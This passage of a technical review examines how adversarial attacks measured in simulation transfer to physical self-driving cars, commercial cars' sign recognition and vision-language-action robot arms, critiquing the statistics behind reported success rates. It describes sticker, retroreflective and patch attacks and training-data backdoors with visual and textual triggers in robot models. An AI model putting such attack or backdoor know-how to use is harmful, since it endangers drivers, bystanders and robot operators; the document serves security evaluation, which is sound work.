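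Corruptions caused slightly more failures on the physical car (206) than in simulation (197), though not for every network. Epoch failed in 72 laps on the physical car and 77 in simulation. The larger difference was in how the failures ended. The simulated car often drifted off the track and came back, while the physical car usually did not. The physical car left the track for good in 39 more laps than the simulated car, and blur and changes in lighting account for 36 of them.

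The adversarial pattern had the opposite result, with 32 failures in simulation and 22 on the physical car. Most of the difference came from Chauffeur, which failed in eight of its twelve simulated laps and in none of its physical ones. DAVE-2 failed every time in both settings. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier and more varied than simulated ones, which makes them harder to attack.

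A simulator could therefore understate the danger from ordinary disturbances and overstate the danger from attacks, for the same car on the same track. Correcting both estimates with a single factor for the reality gap would make one of them worse.

Stocco and colleagues found that no attack did more harm on the physical car than in simulation, and they conclude that developers can reliably test for adversarial attacks in simulation alone. That conclusion is too broad, because the team tried only one attack method and added the pattern in software. The physical car never encountered a printed object, so the experiment did not test for losses from printing or for patches that an attacker has optimised for a real camera.

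The team trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, using separate recordings of human driving. Although the networks had the same structure, some of the difference in robustness may therefore come from their training rather than from the simulator.

### Matching steering, different paths

On undisturbed laps, the steering angles in simulation and on the model car had statistically indistinguishable distributions, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, and its path was less smooth. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have missed these differences and concluded that the simulation was faithful.

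These findings are compatible because a distribution of steering angles doesn't record their order or timing. Two drivers could turn the wheel left and right by the same amounts over a lap, with one making every turn half a second late. In a closed loop, a late correction moves the car, which changes the next image and requires another correction. Stocco and colleagues mention mechanical delays, which the simulated car did not have, as a possible cause.

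The physical car had no position sensor, so the team measured position less directly than in simulation, by training another network to estimate it from the camera images. The average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. This error may account for some of the difference, especially for Epoch, where the effect size was negligible.

In a follow-up, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of a simulation causes the trouble. They used a similar model car, with a camera and a depth sensor, and moved from simulation to reality in steps:

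- In pure simulation, a computer generates both the car's motion and its camera images.
- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the physical car drives around the room, but its software receives simulated images that match its position.
- In mixed reality, the physical car uses its own camera, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into the picture.
- In the real-world test, the car and the obstacles are all physical.

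The first step replaces simulated motion with real motion, and the next replaces most of the simulated image with a real one, so comparing neighbouring steps helps separate errors in the physics from errors in the picture. After hundreds of tests, the team found that the picture mattered more than the physics. Mixed reality came closest to the real-world results and was the only one of the three substitutes to reproduce the real system's failures.

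This suggests that, for physical attacks, real camera images would help more than a more detailed model of tyres and brakes. But if a program inserted the patch into the camera feed, a mixed-reality test would still leave out the effects of printing and lighting.

### What a simulated pass can miss

Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 of the simulated laps in which the model car stayed on the track, and 25 of the matching physical laps (29%) ended in failure. Simulation therefore often gave false confidence. These laps all involved disturbed images, so the figure does not apply to normal driving.

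The team found a way to catch most of these failures with fewer physical tests. They ran each image through the network several times with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. A large spread indicates high uncertainty. If a developer repeated on the physical car only the laps that passed in simulation with above-median uncertainty, they would skip 44 of the 86 tests and still find 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports that 5% are missed, which is four of all 86 laps, but those four are 16% of the 25 failures.

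Simulated tests can also overstate how well a model drives in simulation, because many driving models train on the same situations that later appear in their tests and may pass by recognising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, the most widely used research simulator for driving. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or hay bales across the road.

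Seven recent driving models completed 22.8% fewer routes, on average, when the scene contained something new. The success rate of SimLingo, a model built on a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The new routes could be completed, since a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of them. In the most extreme case, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road on it. The four strongest models dropped from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance and so should not be affected by a picture.

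Gerstenecker and colleagues make the comparison within one simulator, so differences between simulation and reality cannot explain the drop. They don't argue that their results carry over to real roads. Of the seven models, PlanT 2.0 had the best combined score on the familiar routes but scored lower than TransFuser++ on the new ones, so a developer who relied on the familiar routes would have picked the wrong model.

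### Much validation, few checked verdicts

In 222 (94%) of the 235 studies mapped by Lambertenghi and colleagues in their 2026 paper, researchers report some procedure for validating their simulation or measuring its gap from reality. But they rarely check whether a pass in simulation would also be a pass in reality, which is what a safety engineer cares about most.

These studies often use measures that don't directly show whether the system passed or failed. The mapping sorts most of the measures into four families: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sensor measures appear in 107 studies and safety outcomes in 34. Only eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates (how often the automated system has to give up control). Of the 61 studies that combine measures from different families, only nine use at least three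 families, and three use all four.

A study that measures only how closely simulated pictures resemble real ones cannot show whether the car would behave the same way. More realistic pictures may not change its behaviour, while a small timing error can make a car near its braking limit fail a test it would otherwise pass. In Stocco and colleagues' study, the steering angles agreed but the car's behaviour differed.

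Using several kinds of measure does not necessarily solve this, because researchers could report image quality and collision rates side by side without showing that one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies establish that link. They recommend running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and publishing the full table of agreements and disagreements.

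The count is limited because the mapping includes only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, which leaves out any work carmakers keep private. Some studies also have narrower aims. A team that builds a better model of a radar sensor has no particular reason to report collisions, and that omission matters only if someone later cites the work as proof that simulated crash tests are accurate.

### Simulation as a diagnostic test

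The table Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for has the same form as the one doctors use to judge a medical test. A simulation is a quick, cheap test for failure on the road, which is expensive to confirm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scenarios would cause a failure in reality. The simulation flags 12 of these, along with 98 that would not cause one.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
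| Simulation reports a failure | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Simulation reports a pass | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The simulation misses 8 of the 20 real failures, or 40%. Only 12 of the 110 failures it flags are real, or about 11%. Yet it matches the real outcome in 894 of the 1,000 scenarios, so a developer could truthfully advertise 89% agreement with reality. That figure is nearly worthless here, because a simulator that passed every scenario would find no failures and still agree with reality 98% of the time.

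This imaginary simulator is still useful for finding faults. An engineer who repeats the flagged scenarios on a test track will find a real failure about once in every nine tries, compared with once in 50 for scenarios picked at random. The simulator is much less useful for showing that no faults remain. The eight failures it missed are among 890 passes, so the engineer would need about 111 track tests to find each one. Running the simulation again would not help if it misses those failures for a systematic reason, such as an unrealistic camera model.

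The share of flags that are real also depends on how the scenarios were chosen. Suppose the same simulator, which flags 60% of real failures and 10% of the other scenarios, runs on 1,000 harder scenarios, of which 200 fail in reality. It now raises 200 flags, of which 120 (60%) are real. The simulator has not improved, and the share of its passes that fail in reality has risen from 0.9% to 10%.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a small version of this test with a full-size car. They built a digital copy of a test track in California and used the same simulator as Wang and colleagues. In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and then walked on. A program varied the timing to find safe and unsafe cases, and the team repeated some of them on the real track with a dummy in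 place of the pedestrian.

Of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulated cases, five (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one of these the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulated cases, 93.3% were safe. These results are encouraging for a method of choosing track tests, but they come from one scenario and few runs, and the team picked the cases deliberately, so neither percentage would apply to ordinary driving. With only eight runs based on unsafe cases, the true share of such cases that would also be unsafe on the track could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

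Averages over ordinary driving are even less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker, unlike bad weather, might search for the eight scenarios that the simulation missed. Someone who can buy the same car and test patches on a private road can keep only the one that works, however rarely such a scenario would arise by chance.

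## Attacks tested on commercial cars

Carmakers don't publish the models that read road signs in their cars, so most researchers have attacked academic models and left open whether their attacks would fool a real car. In 2017 a team designed stickers that fooled a sign classifier it had trained. *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars* (Morris, 2017) quoted the team's caveat that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

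A few later teams tried an attack on a production car, but each team used only one car model and ran each attack once. In their commercial-car study, Wang and colleagues were the first to compare several published attacks on several cars.

### Thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues chose three hiding attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. All three put printed patterns on a real sign. The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with advice from those researchers. Against the models they were designed for, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and SIB did much better than published (84.5% against 60.5%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the results on the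 cars, although this check did not cover transfer to other models.

The team built each attack on two surrogate models: YOLOv5, which finds and labels objects in one step, and Faster R-CNN, which first picks out regions likely to contain objects and then labels them.

The team tested four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The fifth is a decoy to protect the manufacturers' anonymity, and the paper refers to the tested cars only as C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two surrogates, gave 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times in afternoon sunlight, driving at 5 mph and starting about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to recognise even a clean one.

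The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show a stop sign before the car reached it, or failed to show a speed limit as the car passed the sign. The test therefore covered the whole recognition system as sold, but not braking or steering. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two, RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Overall, the attacks succeeded in six of 90 runs, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

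| Attack | Published transfer rate | Frames hidden from six academic detectors | Runs hidden from commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0 of 30 |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 6.67% |

FTE never worked in these tests, although it had by far the highest published transfer rate and its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. RP2, which had the lowest published rate, worked all three times it was tried on C2's stop sign.

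When Wang and colleagues printed all three attacks and tested them outdoors on the same six academic detectors (third column of the table), FTE's lead disappeared. Much of the spread in the published rates therefore probably came from differences in how the original teams tested. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% also compares two different units, because the published rates generally count frames and the commercial-car rate counts whole drives past a sign.

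The 6.67% average combines two attacks that reliably fooled one car with 28 that apparently did nothing, so it isn't the risk that any driver faces. If every combination had a 6.67% chance of working in each run, between five and six of the 30 should have given a mixed result, with one or two successes in three runs. None did, which would happen only about 0.2% of the time. An attacker with access to a C2 could try all six stop-sign patches in an afternoon and keep the two that work. Judged by whether any patch works, one of the five pairings of car and sign was vulnerable.

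The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because the figure counts all sales by five brands, including the decoy brand, and the team tested only one model from each of the other four.

### How long the cars remember a sign

The low success rate made Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars were doing more than detecting signs frame by frame. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had stood. If the car had stored a stop sign, the symbol stayed on the display until the car passed that place. A stored speed limit appeared as the car went by.

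C2, C3 and C4 stored the sign in memory in every run, even after detecting it for one second and waiting for 60 seconds, while C1 never stored it. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation because the car keeps the sign in memory until it reaches a certain place, rather than for a set time. The design is sensible because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it, and a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards.

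### From success per frame to success per approach

One clear detection is enough for a car with this memory, so a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues used this to write two formulas that estimate how often an attack would succeed over a whole approach.

Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ can first recognise a clean sign at distance $d$ and needs to see it for a time $t$ to store it. The car covers $vt$ metres in that time, so the approach contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches in which it could store the sign. Let $f_j$ be the chance that the attack succeeds in stretch $j$, and assume the stretches are independent. A hiding attack must succeed in every stretch, so it succeeds with probability $f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_m$. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so it succeeds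 with probability $1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$.

Researchers usually measure success in distance bands of their own choosing, such as every five metres. If there are $n$ equal bands, each contains $m/n = d/(nvt)$ stretches, so the rate in band $i$, $f^i$, enters the product that many times:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f^i_{\text{HA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f^i_{\text{AA}}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

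HA stands for hiding attack and AA for appearing attack. If a stretch overlaps several bands, the team uses the average of their rates.

With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, SysHA is $0.5^5$, or 3.1%, and SysAA is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 96.9%. The two attacks look equally good per frame but differ by 93.8 points per approach. This is the largest difference that five stretches can produce, although the paper writes it as "⩾93.8%", as if it were a minimum. With 90% success in each stretch, the rates are 59% and over 99.9%, a difference of 41 points. If the attack always works or never works, there is no difference.

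Wang and colleagues then applied the formulas to printed attacks they had filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. In the table below, "own detector" means the model the attack was designed for, using full access to its internals.

| Attack | Tested on | Success per frame | Calculated success per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | Own detector | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding | Own detector | 87.1% | 45.1% |
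| FTE, hiding | Own detector | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| SIB, hiding | Six other detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| SIB, appearing | Own detector | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing | Six other detectors | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Hiding attacks succeed less often per approach than per frame, and appearing attacks succeed more often. A carmaker who relied on success per frame would therefore overestimate the threat from hiding attacks and underestimate the threat from appearing ones. Success per frame can also rank two appearing attacks wrongly. SIB's false sign, for example, did slightly better per frame on the six other detectors than on its own, but 23 points worse per approach.

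RP2's fall is the easiest to understand. The patch hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the sign would be clearly visible. Some of its long-range success may not be due to the patch, because RP2's own detector, YOLOv2, missed every clean sign beyond 20 metres in the earlier simulated-driving study.

The calculation also changes which improvements to an attack seem worth making. SIB's inventors had proposed nesting a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. When Wang and colleagues added this to RP2's appearing attack, success per frame rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but calculated success per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%. The same asymmetry applies to defences, because a defence against hiding attacks needs to reveal the sign in only one stretch, while a defence against appearing attacks has to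 work in every stretch.

The paper leaves open what happens when an attack makes a car misread one sign as another. The attack has to work at long range if the car keeps its first reading, but close to the sign if a later reading replaces it.

### How far to trust the formulas

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how long each car needs to see a sign before storing it. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough, but the team tried nothing shorter. It therefore averaged its results over times from 0.05 to 1 second and speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. For SIB's hiding attack on its own detector at 30 mph, the formula gives a success rate of about 70% if the car needs a full second and about 0.1% if a single frame is enough. The reported 45.1% is an average over this wide range, so it may not be close to the rate for any particular car.

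The formulas also treat stretches as independent, as the 2023 driving study did with frames, although real misses cluster. If all five stretches in the example above always had the same outcome, the hiding and appearing attacks would both succeed in 50% of approaches, and the 93.8-point difference would disappear.

If one clear frame is enough for the car to store a sign, a hiding attack can't succeed more often than it does in its worst band, whether or not the bands are independent. For RP2 that limit is 10.0%, so RP2 is weak either way. For SIB the limit is 56.6%, while the formula, which assumes independence, gives 0.1%. The verdict on SIB therefore depends much more on that assumption.

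### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason the attacks did so badly on commercial cars. They point out that the calculated transfer rate for hiding attacks, an average of 12.6% across the three attacks, is similar to the poor results on the cars.

The results for individual cars don't fit this explanation well. C1 had no memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, yet all six stop-sign patches failed on it in all 18 runs. C2 had a memory and was the only car that any attack fooled.

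The comparison between C1 and C2 has a weakness. The test counted an attack as a failure if the car could display the stop sign before passing it, so even a brief display by C1 could have counted against the attack, much as if the car had kept the sign in memory. This could at most explain why C1 did no worse than the others, and it doesn't explain C2's result.

Memory could still have contributed to the failures on C3, C4 and C2's speed limit sign. A simpler explanation is that the patches may not have transferred to those cars' models, in which case they would have failed even without a memory. The display doesn't show what the model detects in each frame, so we can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

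The parked-car method could separate them. A researcher could show a patched sign to C3 for one second at each of several distances, hide it, and drive past to see whether the car had stored it. If the patch hid the sign at most distances but not all, memory would probably be why the patch failed on a moving car. If the car stored the sign at every distance, the patch never worked on that model.

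The test speed also makes the similarity between 12.6% and 6.67% hard to interpret. The team calculated the first figure for 25 to 35 mph but drove the cars at 5 mph, which gives a car with a memory many more chances to detect the sign. Suppose a car can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, and a patch hides the sign in 80% of one-second stretches. At 30 mph, the approach lasts about 2.2 stretches, and the formula gives the attack a success rate of 61%. At 5 mph, it lasts about 13.4 stretches, and the rate falls to 5%. If memory matters as much as the paper suggests, the rooftop test was unusually hard for hiding attacks, and some patches that failed there might work at road speed.

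By the same reasoning, the two successful patches must have been very effective against C2. To have even a 50% chance of hiding the sign throughout one approach at 5 mph, a patch must succeed in about 95% of the stretches. The researchers speculate that C2's manufacturer may have tuned its system to avoid false detections, or that the car may use an older model than the academic ones. Outsiders can't check either explanation without access to the system.

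Some cars could combine the camera with a map of known signs, but the tests rule this out as an explanation for the failures, because no map would have included signs that the team had just put up on a car park roof. On a public road, such a map might protect a car from a patch on a permanent sign, but the team found no evidence that any of the brands it tested uses one.

### What three runs can show

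An attack that never worked in three runs could still work fairly often. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which that chance is still at least 5% is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the exact upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
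| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Each of the 28 failed combinations could therefore have a true success rate as high as 63%. By the same calculation, the two that succeeded every time could have true rates as low as 37%.

Three failures are still evidence against a very high success rate. If FTE succeeded in 89.8% of drives, it would fail three times in a row only about 0.1% of the time. But at RP2's published rate of 18.9%, three failures in a row would occur about 53% of the time, so a 0 out of 3 result hardly contradicts that rate.

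Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results, because each combination gave the same outcome all three times. Three matching outcomes are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works in one drive out of five will fail three times in a row about half the time. Their practical reason for not doing more runs is better. Three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and 30 runs would have taken at least ten, during which the sunlight would have changed.

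FTE failed in all 30 of its runs. If the runs were independent, pooling them puts its average success rate over those ten combinations below 9.5%. But the three runs of each combination used the same print and car under similar light, so a flaw in the print would have spoiled all three. If each set of three counts as only one independent run, the limit rises to 26%.

### Later tests at night and with false signs

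Two papers from November 2025 report much higher success rates on commercial cars, using attacks that the earlier study did not test on its 2023 and 2024 models.

In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) used patches of retroreflective sheeting, the material that makes road signs shine in headlights. The patches match the colour of the part of the sign they cover, so they are hard to see by day. At night they reflect a car's headlights straight back towards it, which changes how the sign looks to the camera. The team measured four commercial materials, simulated how they reflect light, and used a program to search for the best size and position for each patch.

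The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts on a 2024 Toyota Yaris and 75% on a 2024 Nissan E-Note. In a survey, people rated the patched signs almost as natural as ordinary ones, with an average of 2.04 against 1.81 on a five-point scale where lower is more natural. Earlier sticker attacks scored 3.69 or higher.

The patches do almost nothing until headlights shine on them, so a test in afternoon sunlight, like the one on the car park roof, would have missed this weakness. The result doesn't contradict the earlier failures, since the cars, attacks and lighting were all different. But the failure of three sticker attacks in daylight is weak evidence of how well a car resists physical attacks in general.

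Ma and colleagues, two of whom were on the earlier commercial-car team, tested the other kind of attack. On a sunny afternoon, they drove two unnamed production cars past their DiffSign posters, which they placed either in front of the car or off to the side. They made ten runs for each arrangement and drove the car away from the site between runs to clear its memory. One car displayed a false 5 km/h speed limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" warning. The overall success rate was 97%.

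Appearing attacks should do well on cars with spatial memory, and DiffSign did. But DiffSign also fooled academic detectors in most frames, so it might have done just as well on a car without spatial memory. A fairer test of the memory explanation would use a weak appearing attack, one that fools the model in perhaps a fifth of frames, on cars with and without spatial memory.

Ma and colleagues also predict that memory would let their false stop sign succeed every time at night, although it fooled the detector in fewer than half of the night-time frames. They did not test this prediction on the cars, because their car tests took place only in sunshine and did not use stop signs.

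A false sign on the display doesn't necessarily change how a car drives. In Ma and colleagues' simulated driving test, the car stopped for the DiffSign poster in all ten runs but never for SIB's false stop sign, even though SIB's appearing attack scores highly on SysAA. The team explains that the simulated car recognised SIB's sign too late. In outdoor video, SIB's sign worked only from about 15 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to brake hard from 30 mph. Under SysAA, an attack succeeds whenever the false sign appears, even if the car has no time left to react.

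### What the public and the manufacturers heard

UC Irvine (2025), where most of the commercial-car team worked, announced in a press release that stickers on signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles" and could trigger emergency braking and speeding. The cars tested had human drivers, and the researchers recorded only what appeared on the display. The release also describes some vehicles detecting nonexistent signs, but the team tested only sign-hiding attacks on the commercial cars. The team's evidence on false signs came from academic detectors and the SysAA formula. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in the release that memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". Eight months later, Ma and colleagues supplied evidence of false signs from real cars, though for signs other than stop signs.

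Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars before publishing and agreed to keep the models anonymous. None of the manufacturers appears to have replied publicly. Owners of the five listed cars therefore can't tell whether theirs is the model that missed the stop sign, or whether the manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

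## Physical attacks on robots controlled by vision-language-action models

The commercial cars recognised every clean sign and showed the result on the dashboard, so researchers could attribute each missed sign to the patch. The effect of an attack is harder to judge on robots controlled by VLA models, because they output movements instead of labels and often fail without any attack.

At each step, the model typically sends the arm seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA, an open-source model that many of these studies attack, sorts each change of position or rotation into one of 256 bins. Any wrong label is an error for an image classifier, but Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that a robot that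 picks the neighbouring bin moves almost exactly as it should. Some larger errors don't matter either. In their simulated tests, patches designed to stop the arm from moving along any one of the three position axes made the robot fail its task over 99% of the time. Patches designed to stop it from turning about one axis made it fail only 67.6% of the time, because tasks such as picking up a bowl don't need that turn.

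Errors can also build up over a rollout. A one-millimetre error at each of 100 steps leaves the gripper 10 centimetres off target if the errors all point the same way, but typically only about one centimetre off if their directions are random. However, the policy receives new camera images as the robot moves, so it can correct course. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that robots usually recovered from one older attack, and that short, tightly constrained movements were the hardest to disrupt. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) adds that on a real robot, motion smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for bad decisions.

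Many arms also carry a camera on the wrist. As the arm moves, a patch that stays still in the room changes size and angle in this camera's picture, and can leave it. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave each simulated camera its own patch because they couldn't work out in real time how one patch would look to both. A real attacker would have to make a single object work for every camera that sees it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested a single object, a patterned sphere with a three-centimetre radius. In simulation, it lowered success rates by 16 to 21 percentage points when only the wrist cameras could see it, and by 12 to 15 when only the overhead camera could. A five-centimetre sphere worked less well because it often extended beyond the edge of the picture.

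### When ordinary failures count as attacks

Most of the simulated tests use LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of LIBERO attempts with no patch in view, and in 46.3% of attempts in the suite with the longest tasks. Counting every failed task as a successful attack would wrongly attribute failures like these to the attacker.

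*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested three attacks on the VLA model π0-fast, both in LIBERO and on a real robot arm. One attack was a printed patch. The other two were backdoors, in which an attacker plants altered examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves when it sees a trigger. On the real arm, the trigger was a blue cube, which one of the backdoors combined with the word "magic" in the instruction.

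| Attack | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The robot does not complete its task | 24.75% | 42.5% |
| TabVLA, a backdoor | The arm stays still | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| BackdoorVLA, a backdoor | The robot performs the attacker's task | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The patch scores as more dangerous in the physical test than in simulation, but the score is one minus the task success rate, so it depends heavily on how often the robot fails without the patch. The paper's main text does not give that failure rate for the model in the physical patch test.

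The closest available figures come from the backdoored versions of π0-fast, which the team also tested without their triggers. Three of these versions were in simulation, one backdoored with a visual trigger, one with a textual trigger and one with a combination of the two.

| LIBERO suite | Failures with the patch | Failures of backdoored models, no patch or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 14.4% | 14.0–17.0% |
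| Spatial | 26.0% | 10.0–16.0% |
| Goal | 15.8% | 18.8–26.0% |
| Long | 42.8% | 39.0–45.0% |
| Average | 24.75% | 22.25–24.5% |

On this comparison, the patch had a visible effect only in the Spatial suite. In the Goal suite, the patched model failed less often than the backdoored models did in unaltered scenes. But the poisoned training data may have made the backdoored models less reliable, so the patch may have done more harm than the table suggests.

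The same problem affects the physical test. With the patch in view, the robot completed its task 57.5% of the time. The backdoored robots completed theirs 60% of the time without a trigger. If the patched model would also have succeeded 60% of the time without the patch, the patch lowered its success rate by 2.5 percentage points and caused about 4% of otherwise successful attempts to fail. If it would have succeeded 95% of the time, the patch lowered its success rate by 37.5 points and caused about 39% of otherwise successful attempts to fail. The reported 42.5% failure rate fits either case, so we can learn almost nothing about the patch's effect from that figure alone. In discussing another attack, Li and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell failures caused by the attack from the model's own.

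The simulated figure of 24.75% is an average over 40 tasks, while the physical test, which gave 42.5%, used different objects and a model trained on different demonstrations. The rise therefore does not show that the patch works better on a real arm.

The backdoor scores are easier to interpret, because a robot that fails by accident is unlikely to carry out the attacker's chosen task. TabVLA's fall from 94% to 20% therefore probably means the attack became weaker, though the trigger also changed, from a red dot in the image to a blue cube on the table. The 20% may understate the disruption, because it counts only trials in which the arm stays still throughout, while the paper's photographs show the arm dropping its food halfway through a movement.

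BackdoorVLA's steady score is partly a coincidence. Its simulated average of 48.2% combines suites with scores from 10.0% to 82.2%, and another table in the paper gives an average of 43.2% for what appears to be the same setting. A different choice of simulated tasks could have made the physical result look much better or much worse by comparison.

### Points lost and successes lost

Yang and colleagues do report clean success rates, so their results show what happens when researchers try to correct for those rates. They tested their sphere on two VLA models, RDT and Pi0, with 13 tasks in simulation and five on a real two-armed robot. They report that the attack kept 81.4% of its effect on RDT and 82.2% on Pi0 when moved from simulation to the real robot.

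One of the tasks was to grab a roller. With RDT, the results were:

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the sphere | 72% | 55% |
| Success with the sphere | 33% | 23% |
| Percentage points lost | 39 | 32 |
| Share of successes lost | 54% | 58% |
| Failures with the sphere | 67% | 77% |

The last three rows are $s-s'$, $1-s'/s$ and $1-s'$, where $s$ is the success rate without the attack and $s'$ is the rate with it. The attack is weaker on the real robot when measured by the drop in percentage points, but slightly stronger when measured by the share of successes lost. The failure rate under attack, which Li and colleagues used for their patch, is ten points higher on the real robot, mostly because that robot failed more often even without the attack.

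The same reversal occurs in all ten pairings of model and task. Averaged over the five tasks, the sphere lowers RDT's success rate by 31.4 points in simulation and 25.6 in reality, but the share of successes lost rises from 54% to 59%. For Pi0, the drop shrinks from 38.6 points to 31.8, while the share rises from 51% to 53%. Whether the sphere works better in reality therefore depends on the measure.

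Yang and colleagues' transfer rate divides the points lost in reality by the points lost in simulation, which gives 32/39, or 82%, for the roller. The robot's success rate without the attack limits this ratio. If the sphere had made every attempt fail in both settings, the robot would have lost 72 points in simulation and 55 in reality, for a transfer rate of only 76%, which is lower than the actual attack's. Much of the apparent loss in transfer therefore reflects the real robot's lower success rate without the attack, which the simulator overestimated.

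How well the attack transfers also depends on which simulation the real robot is compared with. The transfer rates use an "easy" mode with a clean table, but the paper also tested a "hard" mode with random lighting, varied materials and irrelevant objects. In hard mode, the sphere lowered RDT's success rate on the same five tasks by an average of 33.8 points and eliminated 94% of its successes. The attack was weaker on the real robot than in hard mode by both measures.

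A factory owner can use the drop in percentage points to work out how many more tasks in every hundred will fail under attack. The drop as a share of the success rate without the attack is a better estimate of how often the attack defeats a robot that would otherwise have succeeded, though it assumes that the attack never turns a failure into a success. Readers can calculate either measure if a paper reports both success rates.

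Another reason for caution is that the ten reported transfer rates are so similar, all between 79.3% and 84.1%. Even with 100 physical trials per condition, chance alone would typically move each rate by about 13 to 26 points, so independent trials of that size should produce a much wider spread. The paper does not explain the similarity or say how many physical trials the team ran. The individual trial records would help to settle how reliable the figures are.

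### Other tests on real arms

Taowen Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials on a real arm with a fixed camera. One type of patch made the robot fail in every simulated rollout and in 43% of the real trials, without any adjustment for the printer or camera. According to the 2025 supplement to their paper, they counted only tasks that the robot had completed without the patch. This is better than ignoring how the robot performs without the patch, but some of the failures may still have other causes, because a robot that has succeeded once may fail the next time. If the robot would have repeated its successes 80% of the time without the patch, then the patch caused failure in about 29% of the trials that would otherwise have succeeded, not 43%.

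Some of the paper's other results are labelled "Physical" but come from simulation. The team optimised those patches on data recorded with real robots, then tested them in the LIBERO simulator. The failure rate of up to 100% in that table was therefore not measured on a real robot.

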